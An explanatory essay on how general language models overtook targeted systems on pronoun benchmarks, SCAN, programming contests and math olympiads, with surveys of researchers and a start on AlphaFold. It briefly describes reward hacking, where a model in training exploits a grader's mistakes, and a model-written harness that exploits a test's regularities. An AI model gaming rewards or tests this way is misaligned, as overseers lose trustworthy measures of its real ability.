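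People seem to resolve the trophy sentence by knowing that an object has to be smaller than its container. Other schemas require knowledge about gratitude, or about which of two stacked sacks has to move first. In 2010, one obvious way to give a computer such knowledge was to write it down. Douglas Lenat had started the best-known attempt, Cyc, in 1984, and its staff spent decades entering what became millions of everyday facts in formal logic. Levesque's test did not strictly require anything like Cyc, but according to Kocijan and colleagues, it seemed reasonable at the time to suppose that any program that passed would have to use a body of commonsense knowledge.

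Programs that worked this way did badly, and a 2019 experiment by Arpit Sharma helps explain why. Sharma's reasoning algorithm solved 84.2% of 285 sentences when a person prepared the input and supplied the background knowledge. When software prepared the input, the same algorithm solved fewer than half. So the logic worked well enough, but nobody had a good way to give it the right facts.

The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016, with six entrants. The organizers used a preliminary round of 60 ordinary pronoun problems from books and other published text. The best program, a neural network, scored 58%. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge, but their builders had put in only the facts that the published examples needed, and these programs did no better than chance on new examples.

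Language models can answer these questions without any special-purpose components. The tester replaces the pronoun with each candidate, giving "the trophy is too large" and "the suitcase is too large", and checks which version the model assigns the higher probability. The table lists scores on the standard set of 273 sentences.

| System | Year | Aimed at pronoun problems? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
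| Winner of the 2016 contest | 2017 | yes | 52.8% |
| Rules plus web searches | 2018 | yes | 57.1% |
| Custom LSTM language models | 2018 | yes | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | no | 70.7% |
| BERT with extra training | 2019 | yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa with extra training | 2019 | yes | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | no | 88.3% |

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is Facebook's improved version of it. In one study that used about half of these sentences, people scored 92.1%.

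RoBERTa reached 90% about half a year before GPT-3 came close, and it needed further training on a large collection of pronoun problems to do so. That half-year was the entire lead that targeted work had here. Even the targeted systems owed most of their success to general pretraining, and hand-built knowledge contributed very little. One team's system, which combined BERT with ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, scored 75.5%, while another team's BERT system scored 75.1% without a database.

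### Leaked and biased items, and WinoGrande

Some of the schemas were easier than Levesque had intended. Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations can solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average about 57%. The first program to beat chance on the full set scored close to that, so it may have relied on such associations, but GPT-3 scored far higher.

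Leaks are a more serious worry, because the schemas had been on the web for years. GPT-3's developers found 132 of them in its training text, though in a different format. Accuracy was only 2.6% lower on the items without overlap, so memorization probably accounts for little of the rise. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues argued that much of the apparent progress came from leaks, biased items and lax scoring. Crediting a system only when it gets both sentences of a pair right, for example, lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Performance dropped significantly when they corrected for these problems. But as Kocijan and colleagues point out, Elazar's team tested systems with extra training on labeled examples, so the analysis does not apply to models like GPT-3 that had none.

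WinoGrande was an attempt to repair the test. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 pronoun problems. To filter them, the researchers used RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and threw out problems that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, which left 12,282. If a simple classifier can solve a problem it has not trained on, the wording probably gives the answer away.

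The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining problems have no twin, so they lack the protection that made Levesque's design clever. Some problems are also badly written. One asks what was "square" when a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths, though the sentence has already described the tablecloths as square.

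WinoGrande held out for about two years. RoBERTa scored 79.1% and GPT-3 scored 77.7%. By 2021 a version of Google's T5 model with extra training on WinoGrande and related tasks had reached 91.3%, against 94% for people. In 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 with only a few examples in the prompt, so targeted training kept its lead here for longer than it had on the original schemas. (The large set of pronoun problems that brought RoBERTa to 90% on those schemas was WinoGrande, incidentally. The harder test supplied the training data for beating the easier one.)

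High scores on WinoGrande are also somewhat fragile. *WinoWhat* (2025) rewrote the benchmark's validation sentences to put the blank at the end, and models failed on the rewritten versions. It found very little memorization, and most of the leaked items it did find came from academic papers that quoted the benchmark. Both versions of a sentence should require the same knowledge, so part of the original score must depend on the wording. Some of the drop may occur because moving the blank to the end can make a sentence awkward and therefore harder for anyone.

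Critics had predicted some of this. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan, then a graduate student, built one of the first systems to do much better than chance. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the critics were right and that pronoun resolution was a poor proxy for common sense.

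That seems only half right. Hofstadter expected engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence, but GPT-3's developers did nothing special for pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues also suggested that a better test might involve, for example, answering open-ended questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. People now routinely use chatbots for both. Their paper's more lasting point is that even if people need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine may not.

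### SCAN

Someone who learns that "dax" is a verb can immediately make sense of "dax twice and then dax again" without knowing what daxing is. In *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can do the same. They created SCAN, a small artificial language of navigation commands that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump twice after walk left" becomes LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP.

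The networks' accuracy depended almost entirely on how Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing. With a random division, the recurrent networks of the day got 99.8% right. When training covered only commands with short action sequences and testing used longer ones, the best network got 20.8%. In the hardest version, training included every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" appeared only by itself. On test commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2%.

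*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to a bias the networks had learned from the training data, where "jump" never combines with other words. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by the group that created SCAN, used only words that the network had already seen in combinations and tested new arrangements such as "jump around right". The networks generalized considerably more there, but still not systematically. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts a later study in which convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors followed no clear rule either. Other researchers objected in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization, so even a perfect score might not demonstrate it.

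Several groups then built the missing ability into the network. One design separates syntax from semantics by using two channels. The first handles the meaning of each word in isolation, and the second handles word order and decides which word to act on next. Because the second channel never uses the meanings to produce an action, "jump" can fill a slot that only "walk" had filled in training. This design substantially raised scores on the "jump" test, but long commands remained a problem. In 2020 Xinyun Chen and colleagues solved every version of SCAN, including the long commands, by having a neural network operate a small symbolic machine with a stack. The targeted program thus reached its goal about three years after Lake and Baroni set it.

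### Least-to-most prompting

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google got nearly the same result from a general language model without training it on SCAN. They used code-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code as well as text, and a method called *least-to-most prompting*. It works in two stages:

1. The first prompt gives a few examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones. The model does the same for a new command.
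2. The second prompt gives 14 commands with their actions. The model translates the shortest piece first, and each answer goes into the prompt before the model tackles the next, longer piece.

The model got 99.7% of the long commands right. The specialized networks had trained on more than 15,000 examples.

This was only partly a case of scale overtaking a targeted program, because Zhou and colleagues had carefully designed the prompt for SCAN. Their 14 examples cover the language's constructions, and they split commands according to its grammar, which they knew. They also had the model write repeated actions in shorthand, such as "JUMP" * 3, which a small script then wrote out in full. The model therefore didn't have to produce very long sequences, which had been a large part of the difficulty. With a more generic prompt that showed intermediate reasoning (*chain-of-thought*), the same model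 scored only 16%.

SCAN is therefore a weak example of an incidental capability. The general model still needed targeting, but a page or two of examples was now enough, where earlier work had needed a new architecture. Breaking a problem down also carried over to other tasks much more easily than the stack machine did. The comparison is not quite fair to the earlier networks, because they had no prior training, while the general model was trained on much of the web, where "jump" appears in thousands of combinations.

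In 2023, Lake and Baroni kept closer to the original question. They trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small artificial tasks, each with its own invented words and rules, so that it had to practice combining new words. This was the same explicit meta-learning that the few-shot image researchers used, applied to a different target. On a test with nonsense words, the network did about as well as people, who gave the answer implied by the rules about 81% of the time. GPT-4 failed on between 42% and 86% of items, depending on how the researchers presented them. The network's error rate was under 1% on SCAN's "jump" test, but it got all the long commands wrong, so the training had taught it little beyond the kind of composition it practiced.

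General models had similar gaps for a while. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that in a paper from late 2023, GPT models that were then the latest seemed good at multiplication but suddenly got very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. It would be hard to argue now that such models cannot combine familiar parts in new ways. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, completed a formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of code.

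How much data a system needs before it can do this is a separate question. In 2017, Lake and Baroni suggested that a lack of systematic composition was a likely reason networks needed such large training sets. Developers have since supplied those training sets, which solved the practical problem but did not show that the diagnosis was wrong.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP) from May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. Respondents gave their views on about 30 disputed statements and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

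| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should use more insights from areas such as linguistics | 82% | 53% |

The gap in the first row was the largest in the survey. Researchers thought about half of their field believed in scaling, but few did, perhaps because the believers were more vocal. Half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought that some would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts.

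The 83% who disagreed were responding to a strong statement. It covered "any important real-world problem" and allowed only "established existing techniques", with whatever compute and data this century might provide. Someone who expected language models to become enormously useful, but only with better training methods, could reasonably have disagreed, and much of the progress since then has come from such methods. The belief in linguistic structure has held up less well. Michael and colleagues found it surprising even at the time, because the most-cited systems of 2022 used hardly any. The sample also leaned heavily toward American academics who use Twitter, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field.

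### After ChatGPT

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues had just begun interviewing 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. The interviews ran until the following May. Many of the researchers described a cycle they had seen before. A new method appears, and a wave of papers applies it to every available task. Once the easy results run out, people turn to the method's flaws and to new ideas, until one of those ideas starts the next cycle. Senior researchers remembered statistical models displacing hand-written rules in much the same way.

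The researchers Gururaja and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the role of scale. Some saw scaling as the easy phase, a reliable recipe for anyone with the hardware. A minority said that large models were producing real surprises and that people underestimated the engineering involved. Several worried that this cycle was different because everything else was being abandoned, and one knew linguists who had left the field because they felt alienated. Some also spoke of "solving NLP", but when asked what that meant, most hedged, saying that one can solve a benchmark but rarely or never the problem behind it. Researchers had just had the same argument about Levesque's test.

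Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers, who put things more bluntly. In 2020, Chris Callison-Burch, at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the topics of recent students' dissertations and found that five years of a student's work now looked like a month's. Christopher Potts, at Stanford, set out to show colleagues that GPT-3 was a party trick, but after several attempts had to admit that it wasn't. When ChatGPT came out, everyone had the same experience at once. Tom McCoy, a linguist at Yale, noted that researchers often lose a single project to a competitor, but ChatGPT had eliminated "entire types of research". A week after its release, people at a leading conference asked whether that conference would be the last.

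Those harmed were mostly people without secure jobs. Some PhD students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, one of the students, knew nobody who quit but noticed people dragging their feet or becoming cynical. Nazneen Rajani was working at the AI company Hugging Face when it fired part of its research team and told the rest to choose between working on pretraining and post-training.

Researchers responded in different ways. Rajani founded a startup. Iz Beltagy, at the Allen Institute for AI, turned to building open models from scratch because the gap between OpenAI and everyone else had become so large. Julian Michael and Sam Bowman, who had helped produce the 2022 survey, moved to AI companies, where Michael took up alignment research. Kalika Bali, at Microsoft Research India, became more interested in a problem that general models had not solved. A translated math exercise about sharing a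 key lime pie makes little sense to most people in India, and a literal translation system cannot fix that. Anna Rogers, in Copenhagen, wasn't worried at all because she didn't think anyone had solved language.

Interviews like these are useful as history, but they are not a reliable measure of how common each reaction was. Many of the people Quanta Magazine interviewed are prominent, and most of them ended up in good positions. People who left the field unhappily would be harder to find.

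### The 2026 survey of young mathematicians

Mathematicians went through something similar in 2026, and three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed early-career mathematicians during the upheaval. They published the survey in October. According to DeepTech, they had meant to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered it. All the responses came before the Riemann proof.

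Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that, of those who answered the question, 69.9% thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a few months earlier, and 76.3% expected AI to make a permanent academic job harder to get. About 81% had considered changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) adds that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated.

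Romero calls this "what a dying field looks like", which goes well beyond the evidence. The main question was only whether the chance of staying had gone up or down, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone about to leave. People chose whether to respond, and upset people may well have been more eager to. Dugan's friends in NLP stayed even though they were miserable too.

But the models that ended NLP researchers' projects also made their skills more valuable, and within months companies, journalists and Congress were calling them. The mathematicians may lack this advantage, and nothing in the 2026 survey points to comparable demand for them. Some of the survey's respondents have also become more secretive, according to Radar Digital. One described a visitor who learned about a problem the respondent's group was still working on and then presented an AI-generated proof.

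## Competition programming and mathematics: hand-built search against general reasoning training

The models that unsettled young mathematicians in 2026 descend from the *reasoning models* of 2024 and 2025, which were trained through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Before reasoning models, the best AI results in programming and mathematics contests came from language models with a lot of hand-built software around them. This software generated thousands of candidate solutions, tested them and picked a few to submit.

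OpenAI tried both approaches on the same contest, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. Because one laboratory tested both, there is less reason than usual to doubt that each got a fair chance, though the comparison is less controlled than it first appears.

### AlphaCode and the problem of selection

A contest problem describes a task and gives a few sample inputs with the correct outputs. The judges run each submitted program on hidden tests, with limits on time and memory. A language model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries is very useful, but only to someone who can recognize the correct program before submitting it.

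DeepMind built AlphaCode (2022) and AlphaCode 2 (2023) around this idea. According to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), AlphaCode generated about 100,000 programs per problem and chose ten of them by clustering and ranking. This put it near the middle of the field on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs, chose among them more carefully, and beat 85% of participants.

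### The o1-ioi pipeline

OpenAI's o1 was the first large reasoning model. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company turned it into a contest entrant called o1-ioi. The developers first continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, the language C++ and the IOI's submission format. They then built a pipeline around the model:

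1. **Splitting.** Each IOI problem consists of subtasks worth some of the points, and a contestant keeps the best score on each subtask across all submissions. The developers made a separate copy of the problem for every subtask and deleted the information about the others.
2. **Sampling.** The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. **Clustering.** The model also wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and *validators* that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The pipeline kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, until it had 256. Programs that gave identical outputs on all of them went into the same cluster.
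4. **Reranking.** Each program got a score from a learned scoring function, with penalties for errors on the generated tests and for failing the public samples. A cluster's score was the average over its programs, minus a penalty for every program already submitted from it. The developers tuned the weights by simulating earlier IOIs.
5. **Submission.** The pipeline submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants. It rotated through the subtasks, hardest first, and left a subtask alone once it was solved. If a harder subtask included a solved one, the pipeline threw out every program that disagreed with the known solution on the easier inputs.

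Clustering and the penalty for repeats stop the system from using 50 submissions on versions of the same wrong idea. The last rule is especially clever because it uses points already won to test the remaining programs without using more submissions.

At the live contest, o1-ioi had ten hours for six problems. OpenAI later ran its next reasoning model, o3, on the same problems without the pipeline.

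| Model | How programs were chosen | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | full pipeline | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | no selection needed | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | most computation spent on reasoning | 50 | 396 |

The model o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. A gold medal took about 360. Submitting every program the model wrote would have scored 362, so it had already written enough correct programs for gold, but the pipeline didn't select enough of them. The pipeline's selection gained 57 points over random choice, compared with 206 for submitting everything.

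OpenAI's Codeforces results also indicate how much each part of the system contributed. The original o1 had a rating of 1673, and extra training on code raised it to 1807. Simply rejecting programs that failed the public samples raised it to 2092. The rest of the pipeline, including clustering and tuned weights, added another 122 points.

### How o3 came to check its own programs

The developers gave o3 each whole problem in one prompt, without splitting it into subtasks. They sampled 1,024 programs and, without clustering them, submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. On Codeforces, an early version of o3 reached a rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with its full pipeline.

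Some of the pipeline's work had moved into o3's own reasoning. In one example that OpenAI printed, a problem about strings of letters, the model wrote a fast solution and a slow one that tries every possibility. It then compared their results on random strings of up to four letters, a check that human contestants also use. The slow program would exceed the contest's time limit on real inputs, but it is so simple that it is probably right, so any disagreement points to a bug in the fast one.

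Nobody programmed o3 to do this, and OpenAI attributes it to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar kind of training in enough detail to show how such a habit can arise. The model answers the same question 16 times. A program then gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, which depends on whether the result is correct (for contest code, whether it compiles and passes the tests) and whether the format is right. The *advantage* of an answer measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

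$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format but only 4 pass the tests. Those 4 get a correctness reward of 1 and the other 12 get 0. The mean of these rewards is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If answers that contain a brute-force check pass more often, training will make such checks more common, even though the reward depends only on the result.

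The habit has to appear occasionally before training can reinforce it, which is probably one reason the starting model matters so much. DeepSeek saw no meaningful improvement when it applied this training to models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but saw large gains with bigger ones. Its R1-Zero model, which had no human demonstrations of reasoning at this stage, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model's answers grew steadily longer as it learned to check its work and try alternatives.

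### How untargeted was o3?

OpenAI presents the result as evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace procedures designed by hand. This seems right for the IOI-specific procedures. But o3's contest skill was not incidental, since OpenAI had already trained o1 to write and run code, and o3's reinforcement learning also included coding. OpenAI did not, however, target the particular way o3 checked its programs.

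OpenAI also trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the version of o3 that took the IOI test had newer training data than the version rated on Codeforces. That data ended before the contest took place, and OpenAI searched for leaked problems. OpenAI's comparison doesn't include o3 with the pipeline or o1-ioi with o3's simple selection rule. The scores therefore show that a better model could win gold without the pipeline, but not that the pipeline would have added nothing to o3.

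Samadi and colleagues ran something close to the missing experiment on another model. They generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. With 50 submissions per problem, choosing programs at random scored 300 points. Choosing those with the longest reasoning, which is essentially o3's rule, scored 277. Their own pipeline, GenCluster, borrows heavily from o1-ioi's and scored 447, enough for gold. The external procedure thus added almost 150 points over random choice, even though the model could already reason at length.

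Most of that gain came from a tournament between clusters of programs. The researchers showed the language model one program from each of two clusters and asked which was better, repeating this ten times per cluster. Without the tournament, submitting from the largest clusters scored 300, no better than random choice. The most valuable part of the hand-built pipeline in this contest therefore relied on the general model's judgment, in place of o1-ioi's learned scoring function and tuned weights.

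OpenAI also moved to general models. For the 2025 IOI it trained no special model and entered an ensemble of general ones, which finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. OpenAI also entered the September 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which is for university teams. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that its system solved all 12 problems with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". The best human team solved 11 and Google's Gemini solved 10. OpenAI's entry still combined two models that wrote solutions, one of which also chose what to submit, with a sandbox for running code. Like AlphaCode, it generated candidates and selected among them, but a general model now did the selecting.

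Developers of smaller models have kept more of the hand-built search. For example, Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes up to 50 rounds per subtask of the 2025 IOI, with 40 new programs in each round. The prompt for each round includes the judge's earlier verdicts and lessons from related subtasks. Repeated attempts matter for stronger models too. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting had no chance to revise its programs, and it had an advantage over IOI contestants on only one of three tasks. The contestants had five hours and 50 submissions per task, so the result is better evidence of the value of retries than of who programs better.

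### From AlphaProof to proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics went through a similar change, and Google DeepMind worked on both approaches. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialized systems that together solved four of that year's six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A pretrained language model proposes steps, a search procedure explores combinations of them, and every proof that Lean accepts becomes training data for the model. The learning method is AlphaZero, which DeepMind had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. Because little human-written Lean exists to learn from, the team fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into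 Lean. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains its basic loop. A symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the facts about a diagram, but it can't add new points, which is often the creative step in a geometry proof. So a language model suggests a point, the engine derives what now follows, and the loop repeats until it reaches the goal. The system took 19 seconds on the 2024 problem. It added a point that made one angle a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles.

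This approach is limited to problems that the system's special language can express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, 2025) reports that extending the language raised its coverage of the Olympiad's geometry problems since 2000 from 66% to 88%. The share of all those problems that the system solved rose from 54% to 84%. It therefore solved about 95% of the problems it could express, and most of those it still failed to solve could not be stated in its language.

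Both systems also needed people to translate the contest problems by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later these limits were gone. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a general Gemini model read the 2025 problems in English, wrote its proofs in English, and scored 35 points within the students' time limit. The model's Deep Think mode pursues several lines of thought in parallel and can combine them. OpenAI also solved five of the six problems with an experimental reasoning model that used no tools. Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, and said the method was not specific to the task.

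Luong and Lockhart say that the team gave Gemini's Olympiad entry extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a curated collection of good solutions, and some hints about approaching Olympiad problems. That seems like a fair amount of targeting, but The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that DeepMind's Vinay Ramasesh said a Deep Think system without the Olympiad-specific material and instructions could get the same score. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%. If Ramasesh is right, most of the difference came from better reasoning training and more time to think, both of which are useful far beyond the Olympiad.

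The medals are weak evidence that general models had overtaken AlphaProof, because the two results come from different six-problem contests and differ by a single problem. It is more impressive that the general model did without the human translators and three days of computation that AlphaProof needed. DeepMind also continued to develop both of its older formal systems, and AlphaProof's full method appeared in *Nature* that November as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues' *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

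### Why search worked in Lean and disappointed DeepSeek

AlphaProof successfully combined reinforcement learning with search. While developing R1, DeepSeek tried something similar with reasoning in ordinary language and gave up on two well-regarded methods.

A *step-level reward model* (also called a process reward model) is a second model that grades each step of the reasoning, whereas DeepSeek's eventual method checks only the final result. The step-level approach had three problems. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, the model in training learns to exploit the grading model's mistakes, which is known as *reward hacking*.

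Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, explores a tree of possible continuations using a value model that estimates how promising each one is. DeepSeek found that text has far more possible continuations than a board game. Limiting how many the search explored could leave it stuck with mediocre solutions, and a value model good enough to guide each step was very hard to train.

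Lean removes several of these difficulties. Each step in a Lean proof is clearly defined, and the checker determines whether it is valid, so a model can't be rewarded for an invalid step that looks convincing. AlphaProof still has to predict which valid steps will lead to a proof, but it always has reliable feedback to learn from. DeepSeek's experience is therefore better evidence against searching through free text with an unreliable grader than against search in general.

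DeepSeek also cautioned that its failures don't show that the methods cannot work, and wrote that both could help at answering time, for instance when a reward model ranks finished answers. Even a simple majority vote over many answers raised R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. *DeepSearch* (2025) later reported gains from building tree search into the training of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Search during training may well help under some conditions, but R1 became a leading reasoning model without it.

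### What Lean is for in late 2026

By late 2026, general models had moved from contest problems to research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The Riemann proof is the clearest example, and it also shows why formal languages stayed in use after ordinary-language reasoning succeeded. The proof is far too long for any team of referees to read, but a proof checker can work through all of it. People then have the much smaller job of checking that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should.

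AlphaProof had to work inside Lean from start to finish, but today's general models can do much of their reasoning in ordinary language and use a formal version to establish that the result is correct. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about AlphaProof, had already noted that it is difficult to verify the reasoning of models that work in informal text. The Olympiad could rely on expert graders because it had only a handful of short proofs to mark. Developers who need to grade many proofs often use another language model, as *Nemotron-Cascade 2* did on a set of Olympiad-style problems. A model grader is inexpensive and can assess arguments that nobody has formalized, but it can make mistakes that Lean would not.

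The formal-mathematics program was no longer the only AI approach that could produce hard proofs, but its main tool became more useful because general models could write more proofs that needed checking.

### Supplied procedures for strong models

Since o3 could devise its own checks, later models might need no task-specific help. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The general agent used the same code and prompts as on two unrelated benchmarks. The specialized agent had a scaffold built for ARC-AGI-3, which organized its records by level and attempt, required it to keep a written account of how the game works, and decided when to restart. The scaffold contained no extra rules or solutions.

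The scores combine how many levels the agent completed with how few actions it needed compared with people. The last column shows the specialized agent's lead divided by the points the general agent missed.

| Model and reasoning setting | General agent | Specialized agent | Lead | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 53.2% | 18.3 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 71.1% | 18.8 | 39% |
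| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 77.3% | 92.2% | 14.9 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 91.0% | 97.9% | 6.9 | 76% |

The scaffold's lead shrinks as the model improves, as the bitter lesson would predict, but an agent that already scores 91% has only nine points left to gain. The scaffold recovered a growing share of the missing points, so these figures don't support the idea that it was becoming useless. A better model was still worth more than the scaffold. Going from the weakest configuration to the strongest raised the general agent's score by 56 points, and GPT-5.6-sol without the scaffold beat GPT-5.5 with it.

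The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart a game, but the model did not follow them reliably. When Rodionov moved that decision into a small script, the change alone recovered between 34% and 60% of the specialized agent's lead. The specialized agent also used more computation, about 46% more by Rodionov's cost measure in the strongest configuration. Some of its lead may come from the extra computation, and the experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of specialization.

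For weaker models the gains can be much larger. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave strong models 195 labeled examples and had them write *harnesses* (scaffolds) for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. The tests were four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want. Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49%, and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 62%. The best harness, written by GPT-5.5, raised the small model to 91%, close to the 94% it reached with a harness designed by people.

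"Raised the small model" overstates the small model's role, because ordinary code answered 86% of the questions in that run without consulting GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5 had worked out the regularities of the tests and written a program that exploits them. Building a program for one specific task is an old approach, but here a general model wrote it from a small sample of examples, where a research group might once have spent months.

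The same approach was riskier with a better model. Harnesses raised Gemini-3.5-flash's average score from 76% to 87%, but nearly all of that gain came from the one test of the four whose answers were easiest to capture in rules. In 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and test, the harness made Gemini worse. On questions about nested beliefs (what Anne thinks Bob thinks), its average fell from 82% to 77%, because rules that correct a weak model's mistakes can also override a strong model's correct answers. Anyone who reuses a harness with a new model should therefore also test that model without it.

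## Protein structure and tabular data: programs that language models did not replace

General language models have taken over much of the work that specialized systems once did in programming and mathematics contests. But the leading systems for predicting protein shapes and for making predictions from tables of data still come from teams that set out to solve those particular problems. These teams use transformers and have gained a lot from scale, but they train on protein data or artificial tables, with little use of human text.

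### What AlphaFold 2 built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 biologists had done it for about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

Every two years, the CASP contest tests methods for predicting protein structures on newly solved, unpublished examples. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter), less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

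AlphaFold 2 begins by searching databases for related proteins and aligning their sequences. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close to each other.

The network also keeps a *pair representation*, a grid with one entry for every pair of amino acids, which describes how the two relate in space. These entries have to be consistent with each other, because real distances obey the triangle inequality:

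$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

If amino acids $i$ and $k$ are 5 ångströms apart, and $k$ and $j$ are 4 apart, then $i$ and $j$ can't be more than 9 apart. The network therefore updates its entry for each pair $ij$ using the entries for $ik$ and $kj$. This design doesn't force the result to satisfy the inequality, but it makes the inequality easier to learn.

A *structure module* then produces coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and moves all of them at once. The module is *equivariant*, which means that if the whole protein rotates, the predicted movements rotate with it, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. Extra penalties during training discourage chemically impossible structures.

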